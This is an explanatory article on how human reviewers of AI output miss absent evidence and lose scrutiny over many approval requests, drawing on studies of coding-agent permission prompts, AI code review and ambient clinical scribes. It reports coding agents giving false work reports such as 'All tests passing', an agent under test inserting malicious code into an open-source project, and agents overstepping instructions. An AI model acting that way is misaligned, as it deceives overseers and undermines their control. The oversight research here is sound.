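# Training Human Reviewers of AI Output to Notice Missing Evidence and Resist Approval Fatigue

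## What reviewers of AI output are asked to do, and how to tell whether they do it

A reviewer of AI output must accept, reject or query what an AI system has written or proposes to do before it takes effect. Programmers do this when a coding tool asks permission to run a command, and physicians do it when software drafts their notes. Organisations rely on reviewers to catch the system's mistakes, but reviewers fail in two typical ways. One is overlooking missing evidence, meaning support that a claim or request needs but the material in front of the reviewer lacks, such as a test log, a source, a contrary result or an unexamined case. The other is approval fatigue, a decline in scrutiny, with or without physical tiredness, as a reviewer handles many similar requests, most of them harmless.

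### Three review tasks

The first task is approving an action. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs shell commands, typed instructions that a computer carries out at once. Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, long asked users by default for approval before it ran a command or modified a file, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In August 2026, Anthropic handed most of these decisions to an automated check in new sessions on several subscription plans. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

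The command `git reset --hard` returns a project to its last committed version and discards any later changes to its files. Its text is the same whether it would discard nothing or a week's work, so a reviewer needs to know the project's current state to decide whether to approve it. Anthropic now feeds that state to its automated check before commands of this kind, but a human reviewer who sees only the command has to look it up.

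Signing a draft is a different job because the reviewer puts their name to the text. An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note. Under NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, the clinician is accountable for the accuracy of what enters the record. The clinician must check every note soon enough for the review to be meaningful, and correct any errors before it is filed. The guidance also allows the organisation to delete the recording and transcript after the clinician signs the note, so sign-off may be the last chance to compare the note with what people said.

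*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which physicians assessed 356 draft notes from their own clinics. They found accidental omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations (content that nobody had discussed in the visit) in 11.5%. Nineteen drafts contained an error that the physicians rated as a risk of serious harm if nobody corrected it. One of the most serious errors was the omission of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. A physician who checks such a note sentence by sentence may find nothing to correct, because every sentence in it can be true. The physicians also judged the drafts from their own memory of the visits, so the real number of omissions may be higher.

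The last task is judging an AI system's report of its own work. A programmer who leaves a coding agent to work alone for an hour rarely follows each step and instead relies on the final summary, which often includes a statement that all tests passed. (Tests are small programs that check whether software behaves as intended.) *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 work reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%.

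A claim about tests can be wrong or misleading in several ways. Sometimes the delivered code was never tested. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, records that in one task, agents vouched for code that had never run in its final form in four of the six unsupported reports. In other cases, the tests pass but don't cover the faulty code. In an example from *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, an agent that had changed nothing announced "All tests passing" and declared the system ready for release. The visible tests covered only whether the code would load and how it handled empty input. Yang and colleagues describe a milder case, in which an agent tested a plugin against a simulated substitute for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds and assured the user that it should start normally. The plugin hung when the user tried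 it immediately afterward.

A reviewer who is told "all tests passed" should expect at least a log. The reviewer also needs to know which version of the code the tests ran on and what they covered.

The two failures often occur together. Suppose a reviewer has thirty reports to clear before a meeting, and the first twenty were fine. The twenty-first states that all tests passed but has no log attached, and the reviewer accepts it. Because of approval fatigue, the reviewer looked only long enough to notice an alarming sentence, not a missing file. Either failure can also occur alone. A fresh and careful reviewer may miss the absent log on the first report of the day because they don't know there should be one. A fatigued reviewer may approve a destructive command whose danger is in plain view. To correct the problem, a trainer needs to know which of these happened.

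### Complacency, bias and two kinds of error

Psychologists studied people who supervise machines long before language models existed, and their terms also apply to reviewers of AI output. The usual reference is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its known reliability warrants. Automation bias means using a machine's output as a substitute for one's own search and judgement. Parasuraman and Manzey see the two as overlapping, with attention central to both, and conclude that training does not prevent automation bias.

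Researchers still disagree about whether automation complacency and automation bias are two phenomena or one. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, sets out the dispute and then uses the terms interchangeably. The distinction is useful to anyone who supervises reviewers, because complacency shows in what a reviewer opens and reads, while bias shows in the decision, when reviewers adopt the machine's answer without forming their own. A physician who signs notes from an error-prone scribe after reading only the first lines is complacent even if every note is right. But complacency means checking less than the system's record warrants, so a reviewer who only spot-checks a system with a long record of reliability may not be complacent.

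Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the reviewer fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a reviewer using a coding tool that highlights risky commands in red might let through a command that deletes a database because it wasn't highlighted. In a commission error, the reviewer follows a wrong recommendation from the machine. One of the Davis drafts contained an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had never proposed. A physician who signed that note and acted on it would commit this kind of error. Both kinds are overreliance, which means accepting AI output that the reviewer should have rejected or checked.

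The word "omission" can refer to a gap in a draft or to a reviewer's failure to act. Taylor counts accidental omissions, meaning things the software left out of the draft, whereas an omission error is the reviewer's failure. The 64 Davis drafts with omissions therefore don't show how many omission errors the physicians made, since a physician may have noticed the gap and filled it. Content that an AI system left out and the reviewer needed is called missing evidence, and "omission error" is best kept for the person.

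### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

In July 2026 an AI agent under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. A human maintainer recognised the change as harmful and rejected it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

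Measuring how often a reviewer succeeds takes three numbers, because a single success, however important, does not show this. Below, to "stop" an item means to reject or query it.

- The catch rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer stops. Statisticians call it sensitivity.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly stops, or one minus what statisticians call specificity.
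- The base rate is the share of all items in the queue that are faulty.

Consider a queue of 1,000 requests, 10 of them faulty, so that the base rate is 1%. A reviewer who approves 97% of the requests makes 30 rejections. Those 30 may include all 10 faulty requests or none of them, and the approval rate is the same either way. Here are both possibilities, with two extreme reviewers for comparison:

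| Reviewer | Faulty requests stopped (of 10) | Sound requests stopped (of 990) | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Rejects 30, including all the faulty ones | 10 | 20 | 100% | 2% | 98% |
| Rejects 30, none of them faulty | 0 | 30 | 0% | 3% | 96% |
| Rejects everything | 10 | 990 | 100% | 100% | 1% |

The last column, the share of correct decisions, is misleading. The person who approves everything without reading scores higher on it than the person who catches every fault, because nearly all the requests are sound and approving them is correct. Any measure that combines sound and faulty items will mostly reflect decisions on the more common kind. The fact that a reviewer rejects some requests also proves little, because a reviewer who rejected 30 at random would miss all ten faulty ones about 74%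 of the time.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove rubber-stamping. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It may well be right about the reflex, but a perfect reviewer of safe commands would also approve nearly all of them. Anthropic also observes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The difference could arise because people read plans but merely click through commands, because plans more often deserve rejection, or because plans leave more room for differences of taste.

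The approval rate becomes informative once the base rate is known, at least roughly. A reviewer cannot catch more faulty items than he or she stops, so the catch rate cannot exceed the share of items stopped divided by the base rate. If 1% of shell commands are faulty, a reviewer who approves 97% and stops 3% could have caught every faulty one. But in the sample of agents' work reports that Yang and colleagues examined, 37% contained a false or unsupported claim. At that rate, about 370 of every 1,000 reports need at least a query. The same 97% approval rate would mean that the reviewer had stopped only 30 reports and caught at most 8% of the faulty ones.

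Counts of edits need the same care. The software vendor in the Davis pilot could supply editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 143 of them (about 15%) unchanged. This was not necessarily negligent, since the physicians reported no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, and many of the unchanged notes may have needed no edits. A physician who rewords half a note for style may still overlook the missing scan.

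Computing a catch rate requires knowing which items were faulty, and a log of approvals does not record this. An organisation can either have experts re-examine a sample of past decisions, including approvals, or add seeded cases, which are items it already knows are faulty.

### Why rejecting more is not the same as reviewing better

If a manager worried about rubber-stamping rewards reviewers only for the faults they stop, a reviewer who rejects everything earns full marks. That reviewer is useless, because all the sound work stops too and colleagues learn nothing from a rejection that would have come anyway. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, notes that "A test that scores only hits rewards suspicion". It proposes placing true but surprising statements beside the errors and counting how many of those true statements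 the candidate wrongly changes. Researchers who study people checking face-recognition matches likewise compute the rates of both correct and mistaken rejections, and *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) does so at six levels of the reviewer's stated certainty.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how far a catch rate can mislead. In its experiment, five language models reviewed restaurant recommendations against a user's criteria. Each faulty recommendation broke exactly one criterion, and the evidence against it was always in view. Together the models caught more than 99% of the faulty recommendations. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct ones, and 96% when the recommendation came with a longer account of the checks supposedly behind it. Judged only by its catch rate, that model would have looked like an excellent reviewer. People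 may respond differently to such accounts, so these percentages can't be applied to human reviewers, but scoring people only on what they catch has the same problem.

Signal detection theory, the branch of psychology from which these measures come, separates a reviewer's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones from the reviewer's readiness to reject. With H for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate, the two quantities are

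d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A larger d′ means better discrimination. A lower c means that the reviewer needs less reason to reject.

Suppose one reviewer catches 80% of faulty items with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and a colleague catches 95% with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Both have a d′ of about 2.5, and they differ only in c, which is +0.4 for the first and −0.4 for the second. In the queue of 1,000 requests with 10 faulty ones, the colleague would stop, on average, one or two more faulty requests and about 150 more sound ones. That may be worthwhile if a single faulty request could destroy a hospital's records, but may not be if the worst outcome is a misnamed file. An employer can move a reviewer from one position to the other by changing the instructions, without making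 the reviewer any better at telling faulty work from sound.

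## Why scrutiny falls as requests accumulate

Most coding agents ask for approval one step at a time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 systems in production, most of which pause for approval before every shell command or every call to an outside service. According to Anthropic, a programmer using Claude Code may face dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

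Two studies from 2026 looked at how people's scrutiny changes over a long series of requests. One planted a dangerous command among routine ones, and the other examined seven months of code reviews.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

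The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check stopped 937 of them, or 89%. The check blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed, so both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the check's would have raised the share stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers did worse in longer sessions, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. But even early on, they approved about five dangerous commands in six, so most of the failure was present before many requests had accumulated. They may have brought a habit of clicking to approve from earlier work, not understood the commands, or seen no reason to protect a test environment. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

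It is also unclear how much of the fall the earlier prompts caused. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The comparison would be sound if the command's position had been random, but Anthropic states only that it came "partway through each session". Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click, and might have approved a dangerous command at the fifth prompt too. Anthropic also does not report the size of the late group, so the margin of error for the 5% is unknown.

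The published figures also omit the human false-alarm rate, which is the share of routine prompts the testers refused. Without it, nobody can tell whether the testers became worse at recognising danger or just readier to approve. Suppose they refused 3% of routine prompts throughout, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse permission prompts in ordinary use. Their d′, which measures how well they distinguished dangerous commands from routine ones, would then have dropped from about 0.9 to 0.2, and by the end they would hardly have been able to tell the two apart. But if their refusals of routine prompts fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ would have stayed at about 0.9, and they would only have become readier to approve.

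The testers had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. In real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm, and users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chose which mode. Still, manual approval let some serious harm through on real projects.

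Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made its automated check the default, and a low human catch rate supported that decision. Anthropic did not list the commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious the danger was. An obviously dangerous command is also an easy test for an automated check. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the check had missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. These reservations weaken the comparison between person and machine more than they weaken the finding about human reviewers. Even if the true human catch rate were twice as high, reviewers would still have approved nearly three quarters of the dangerous commands.

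Anthropic reported a 93% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts in a March post and a 97% rate in an August post. Neither post explains how the company counted approvals, so we can't conclude from the difference that users became less careful.

### Seven months of AI-written code

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews that 400 people gave between January and July 2025 to code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss software. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's members examine before accepting them. A reviewer can approve a pull request, ask for changes or only comment.

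The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of the reviews to 42.4% in the last, and requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers also wrote less, averaging 18.6 words per review at the start and 13.5 at the end.

The rise of 14.5 percentage points probably overstates how far individual reviewers changed. Yu and colleagues pooled everyone's reviews and ordered them by how many the person had already done. The median reviewer contributed only 17 reviews, so the last tenth would come from the busiest people, who may have been more approving all along. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews avoids this problem and shows a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change.

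General leniency does not explain the trend, because approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues checked this by collecting reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved 30.7% of the agents' pull requests and 37.8% of those by people. By June, approval of human work had dropped to 29.1%, about ten points below approval of the agents' work. The gap widened further in July, but only 207 reviews of human code were available for that month.

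A more serious rival explanation is that the agents improved. All four main agents in the data received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Better agent code would raise approval of the agents' work but not of human work, and it would give reviewers less to comment on.

Yu and colleagues offer two arguments against this explanation, but neither is strong. First, they found that approval rose with a reviewer's experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. But for any one reviewer, experience and date increase together, and 17 reviews are too few to separate their effects reliably. Second, the reviewers whose approval rose most also cut their comments most, which they take as a sign of declining effort. But a reviewer who reads the whole change and finds nothing wrong will also approve it and write little.

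The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this is no better a measure of effort because it includes the time the request waited in the queue. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload as the explanation. Their records are about equally consistent with reviewers sensibly adjusting to better code. To decide between the two, researchers would need to know which pull requests were faulty and how many of those each reviewer caught.

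### What each explanation predicts

"Approval fatigue" is a name for the decline in scrutiny and does not explain it. Several causes could produce the decline, and they lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Scrutiny depends on | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Number of similar requests already seen | Attention returns when a request looks different |
| Bodily tiredness | Hours awake and time of day | Unrelated tasks suffer too, and sleep restores performance |
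| Vigilance decrement | Time spent watching for rare signals | A break restores detection |
| Low-prevalence effect | Share of faulty items | Catches and false alarms both rise when faults become common |
| Time pressure | Deadlines and length of the queue | Even a fresh reviewer skims the first request |
| Unreadable requests | Clarity of what the reviewer sees | Performance is poor from the start, and more reading time helps little |
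| Reasonable trust | The system's record and the cost of a mistake | Scrutiny stays high where mistakes are costly, and returns after a failure |

More than one of these causes can affect the same reviewer at once. For example, a programmer with a deadline may skim a request that would have been hard to understand even with a careful reading. The table is therefore most useful for deciding what to vary or measure when a reviewer's catch rate falls.

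Habituation means that a response weakens when the same stimulus recurs without consequence. Permission prompts are well suited to producing it because they look alike and nearly all are harmless. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such prompts and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee, who had worried about permissions at first, said "I stopped caring" after the agent kept making similar requests.

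The survey also supports the prediction about novelty, since 63.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at an unexpected request. But reviewers can do this only if they notice that the request is unexpected. The dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment appeared in the same kind of prompt as the harmless ones, so a tester who had stopped reading the text would have seen nothing unusual.

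Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that careful review of code does not always extend to agent actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. General carelessness therefore poorly explains why people approve permission prompts without close review. Habituation is a better explanation, since code differs each time while prompts look much the same. Alternatively, developers may see reviewing code as part of their job and prompts as an interruption.

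### Tiredness without complacency

One laboratory experiment with 32 engineering students gives reason to doubt that reviewers need rest, despite the term "fatigue". The students supervised a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults, and they could verify each diagnosis by opening the relevant instrument readings. The experimenters told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check its diagnoses before starting a repair.

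Each student worked one session in the daytime and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses over the two sessions and then a wrong one near the end of the second. Half of the students saw the wrong diagnosis in the daytime session and half in the night session.

Of the 16 who met it by day, 7 accepted it, compared with only 1 of the 16 sleep-deprived students. The students had also checked more thoroughly at night, opening 97% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, against 92% by day, and taking about three seconds longer before ordering a repair. They were certainly tired, as they reported more sleepiness and effort and responded more slowly to a side task. They seem to have compensated by concentrating on the main task.

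The 7 daytime students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had checked less and less as the session went on. On average, they opened 75.5% of the necessary readings over the session but only 61.5% when the wrong diagnosis came. The 9 who caught the error opened all of them. Because these students were rested, the decline after a run of correct diagnoses shows that automation complacency can occur without sleep loss.

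The experiment shows that bodily tiredness and complacency don't always occur together, so a supervisor can't assume that a well-rested reviewer is still reading the requests. It does not show that exhausted reviewers are reliable. The groups were small, each student saw only one wrong diagnosis, and the students were not working through a long queue. Under a heavier load, they might not have been able to make the extra effort to compensate.

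### When faults are rare

Norman Mackworth's *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948) describes an experiment on detecting rare signals, prompted by the work of wartime radar operators. Observers watched a pointer move in regular steps around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed about one in six double steps in the first half hour and more than one in four in each later half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

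Mackworth's observers had to notice a brief event during long periods in which nothing else happened. A permission prompt, by contrast, stays on the screen until someone answers it, so the vigilance decrement applies more directly to a person watching an agent's running log than to one answering its prompts.

The low-prevalence effect is a closer match because it concerns separate yes-or-no decisions. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They missed more because tools were rarer, not because they had spent longer on the task.

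Later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to observers becoming less willing to report a target, not less able to tell targets from clutter. In signal detection theory, the criterion (c) rises while sensitivity (d′) stays about the same. Low prevalence should therefore reduce false alarms as well as correct detections. If a reviewer stops fewer faulty items than before but just as many sound ones, the cause is probably something other than low prevalence.

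Rarity could explain part of Anthropic's result, since each tester met one dangerous command among many routine prompts, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Wolfe's observers found 70% of the rarest targets, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Rarity also fits the code-review data poorly. Even in the last tenth of the reviews, reviewers withheld approval more often than they gave it, so they still had plenty to object to.

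### Deadlines and unreadable requests

Time pressure can remove scrutiny suddenly rather than gradually. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that when something is due in three hours, "I'm not going to read anything". In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The question combined these three causes, so the result doesn't show how much was due to deadlines. A manager could find out more by comparing the same people's decisions under a deadline and on a quiet day. If time pressure is the cause, the remedy is to change the workload rather than the reviewer.

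Other requests leave out information that a reviewer needs, however much time the reviewer has. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some reports described actual damage, and others described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 31 of these, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to decide.

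One example is the command `python3 setup.py`, which runs a file called setup.py. The file can contain any instructions, but the prompt shows none of them, and the command looks like an ordinary installation step. In another example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. The agent requested approval for a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user could also choose never to be asked about that type of editing command again.

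A reviewer who reads an opaque request ten times may know no more than after the first reading. People who learn that reading rarely helps will probably read less, so opaque requests may also speed up habituation. Opacity and habituation still need different tests. If reviewers miss the danger in an opaque command on their first request of the day but catch it when they can see which files will change, they missed it because they lacked information, not because they weren't paying attention.

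### When less scrutiny is reasonable

Some decline in scrutiny may be sensible. Reading a request is worth the time, on average, if

b × q × L > k,

where b is the probability that the request is faulty, q the probability that reading it will reveal the fault, L the time that an undetected fault would cost, and k the time it takes to read. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is faulty, that reading reveals half of the faults, and that each undetected fault costs four hours of work. Reading then saves about 7 seconds per request on average, and a programmer who spends 20 seconds on each one loses time. If a fault would instead destroy 160 hours of work, reading is worth nearly five minutes.

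The inequality also shows how the other causes can make skipping more attractive. Rare faults lower b, unreadable requests lower q, and a deadline makes each minute of reading harder to spare. Reviewers don't carry out this calculation, and they may misjudge every quantity in it. But it shows that complacency depends on the stakes as well as on the system's record. A quick glance may be enough for a harmless command but far too little for one that could erase a customer database.

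If people's trust is reasonable, then, we can expect them to save their attention for serious mistakes. Practitioners' self-reports partly support this. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 31.8% said they oversee an agent less closely once it has proved reliable. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced Claude Code users let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have shifted some of their attention from individual prompts to how the work was progressing.

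Other results from Wu and colleagues are harder to explain as reasonable trust. Developers of safety-critical systems, whose failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm, reported approving six of the seven types of action in the survey without close review more often than other developers did. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

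Some people who knew about the danger still did not read the requests. But a survey cannot establish that knowing about incidents makes people careless. Developers who approve more freely may have more incidents of their own to report, and those in safety-critical work may rely on other safeguards.

When requests accumulate, many people turn them off. In Anthropic's data, 62% of users had at some point disabled permission prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts disabled. The 97% approval rate excludes actions that ran without a prompt, so it understates how much runs without scrutiny.

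Automatic approval is also prominent in the reports of file damage and weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues found a problem with user review in 105 cases. Of these, 80 involved automatic approval, often because users would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session, and 31 involved an uninformative prompt. Some cases involved both. These counts don't measure how risky automatic approval is, because people seldom publish reports of unreviewed commands that do no harm.

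## Why reviewers overlook evidence that is not there

A missing test log is harder to notice than a false statement because it leaves nothing on the page for a careful reader to come across.

### Five kinds of missing evidence

The missing evidence may be the record of a check, the check itself, a contrary result, part of the material the AI was supposed to cover, or a sound source for a claim. Many of the best-documented examples come from medicine, because researchers can compare an AI scribe's note with a transcript of the consultation. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) does this for 565 notes that three commercial scribes wrote on the same 142 consultations, none with a real patient.

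When a coding agent reports passing tests without attaching a log, the tests may well have run, and the reviewer can find out by asking for the log. In other cases, nobody did the check. One scribe listed an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, as performed in clinic that day, when someone still had to arrange it with reception. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. An undocumented check and a check that never happened look the same to a reviewer, who sees only a claim without evidence. Finding the record resolves the problem only if the check took place; otherwise somebody has to perform it.

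A missing contrary result is hard to suspect because the draft reads well without it. In one consultation, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the scribe's note included a prescription and no allergy information. If the patient had named an allergy to that drug, the note would have omitted the one reason not to prescribe it.

Sometimes the AI never processed part of the material. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on a tool that summarises patients' charts. The tool could process only a limited amount of text, and one physician complained that it had covered just two notes. Such a summary can be accurate about both notes and still leave out a diagnosis that appears only in a third. Newer models can process far more text than the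 2023 model behind this tool, but a reviewer still needs to know which documents went into a summary.

A source may also exist but be out of date or fail to support the claim. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes an experiment in which one AI-drafted reply to a patient contained outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. In a consultation from the scribe audit, a clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the scribe recorded this question as advice the clinician had given during the visit. A reviewer who checks only that the guidance exists and that somebody mentioned aspirin will accept both drafts.

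AI systems can also hide a gap by inventing something to fill it. In one recording of a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible. The AI scribe entered a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a later doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. A blank would have shown the reviewer that the answer was missing.

### How people treat absent information

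In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment they had published two years earlier. They showed college students a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that will not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, ignition, fuel, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

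Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 of every 100 failures under "all other problems" and 39 under the starting system, ignition and mischief branches combined. For the group whose tree lacked those three branches, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8, but it only doubled. That group assigned most of the failures from the missing branches to the branches they could still see.

The instructions had told participants that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so a general reminder that a list may be incomplete was not enough. In a second study, which repeated the result, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that starting failures from any cause were less likely than people who saw the full tree did. A reviewer who reads an AI system's incomplete list of risks may likewise think the whole project is safer than it is.

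In the original work, professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years of experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students were. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study, found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, although they still did not adjust completely. Subject knowledge probably helps reviewers notice missing evidence, but it doesn't ensure that they will.

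Part of the effect may have another explanation. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that participants may broaden the remaining branches to include the removed causes, for example by counting a faulty starter as a battery problem. Participants who did this had not forgotten the faulty starter. This explanation applies less well to a reviewer checking for a test log, since no other document in the report can substitute for it.

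People also have trouble learning from absence, even when they are looking for a pattern. Around 1970, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons with two displays that were identical except for one mark. Pecking earned food at only one of them. When the mark was on the rewarded display, the pigeons learned to peck only at that display. When it was on the unrewarded display, they generally went on pecking at both. Psychologists call this the feature-positive effect. In 1980, Newman, Wolff and Hearst demonstrated it in adults by showing them sets of short patterns and pointing out the special pattern in each set. The volunteers needed about 34 sets to work out the rule when the special pattern was the only one that contained a particular character, but none of them worked it out when the special pattern was the only one that lacked the character.

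Reviewers may learn from experience in the same lopsided way. Someone who has seen several bad reports containing the phrase "should work" will probably come to distrust the phrase. But they may see just as many bad reports without a log and never connect the missing log with the bad reports unless somebody points it out.

Frank Kardes, David Sanbonmatsu and their colleagues studied omission neglect, their term for insensitivity to missing information, mostly in experiments on consumers. Typically, people read a product description that leaves out important features and then rate the product. They are often as confident in their ratings as people who read the full description, although noticing the gap should make them more cautious. Delay makes this worse. In experiments published in 1991, people drew stronger and more confident conclusions about a feature missing from the description when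 they answered later than when they answered at once.

The same researchers also identified conditions that make people notice gaps. People judged a thinly described product more cautiously when they could compare it with a product described in more detail, already knew a lot about that type of product, or had thought about their own criteria before reading the description. The last finding is the rationale for giving reviewers a checklist. The experiments measured how cautious people's ratings were, not how many gaps they found, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of gaps reviewers would catch.

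### When absence is itself evidence

A missing item counts against a claim only if the item would probably have been there if the claim were true. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure that an agent ran the tests. A log appears 95% of the time if the tests ran and 2% of the time if they did not, perhaps because an old log was still in the folder. The report arrives without a log.

In 1,000 reports like this one, the agent would have run the tests in 900, and 45 of those reports would lack a log. It would not have run them in the other 100, and 98 of those would lack a log. So of 143 reports without a log, the tests ran in only 45, or about 31%. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

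P(tests ran | no log) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.045 / 0.143 ≈ 0.31.

A reviewer who overlooks the missing log remains 90% sure that the tests ran, when the evidence justifies only 31%. Asking for the log makes more sense than rejecting the report, since it takes little effort and there is still nearly one chance in three that the tests ran. If the log had been there, the probability would have risen to 99.8%, but the reviewer would still have had to open it to learn whether the tests passed.

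How much a missing log matters depends heavily on how reliably the software attaches one when the tests have run. If it does so only half the time, a missing log lowers the probability that the tests ran from 90% to 82%. If it never does, a missing log leaves the probability unchanged. Reviewers therefore need to know what a particular system normally supplies, and a newcomer who has never seen a complete report cannot judge the significance of a missing log.

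Fabrication makes both the presence and the absence of a record weaker evidence. Suppose an agent produces a convincing log half the time when it has not run the tests. There is then still a 47% chance that the tests ran if the log is missing, and a log that is present raises the probability only to 94%. Similarly, in the case of the invented aspirin allergy, if a scribe fills in answers it did not hear, a completed allergy field is weaker evidence that the patient answered the question.

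Clinical notes are also selective by design. A physician may leave out a normal finding because it has no bearing on the patient's problem, so a reader can infer little from its absence. A reader can infer more when a new prescription has no allergy information beside it, because clinicians normally record allergies before prescribing.

### How often AI drafts leave things out

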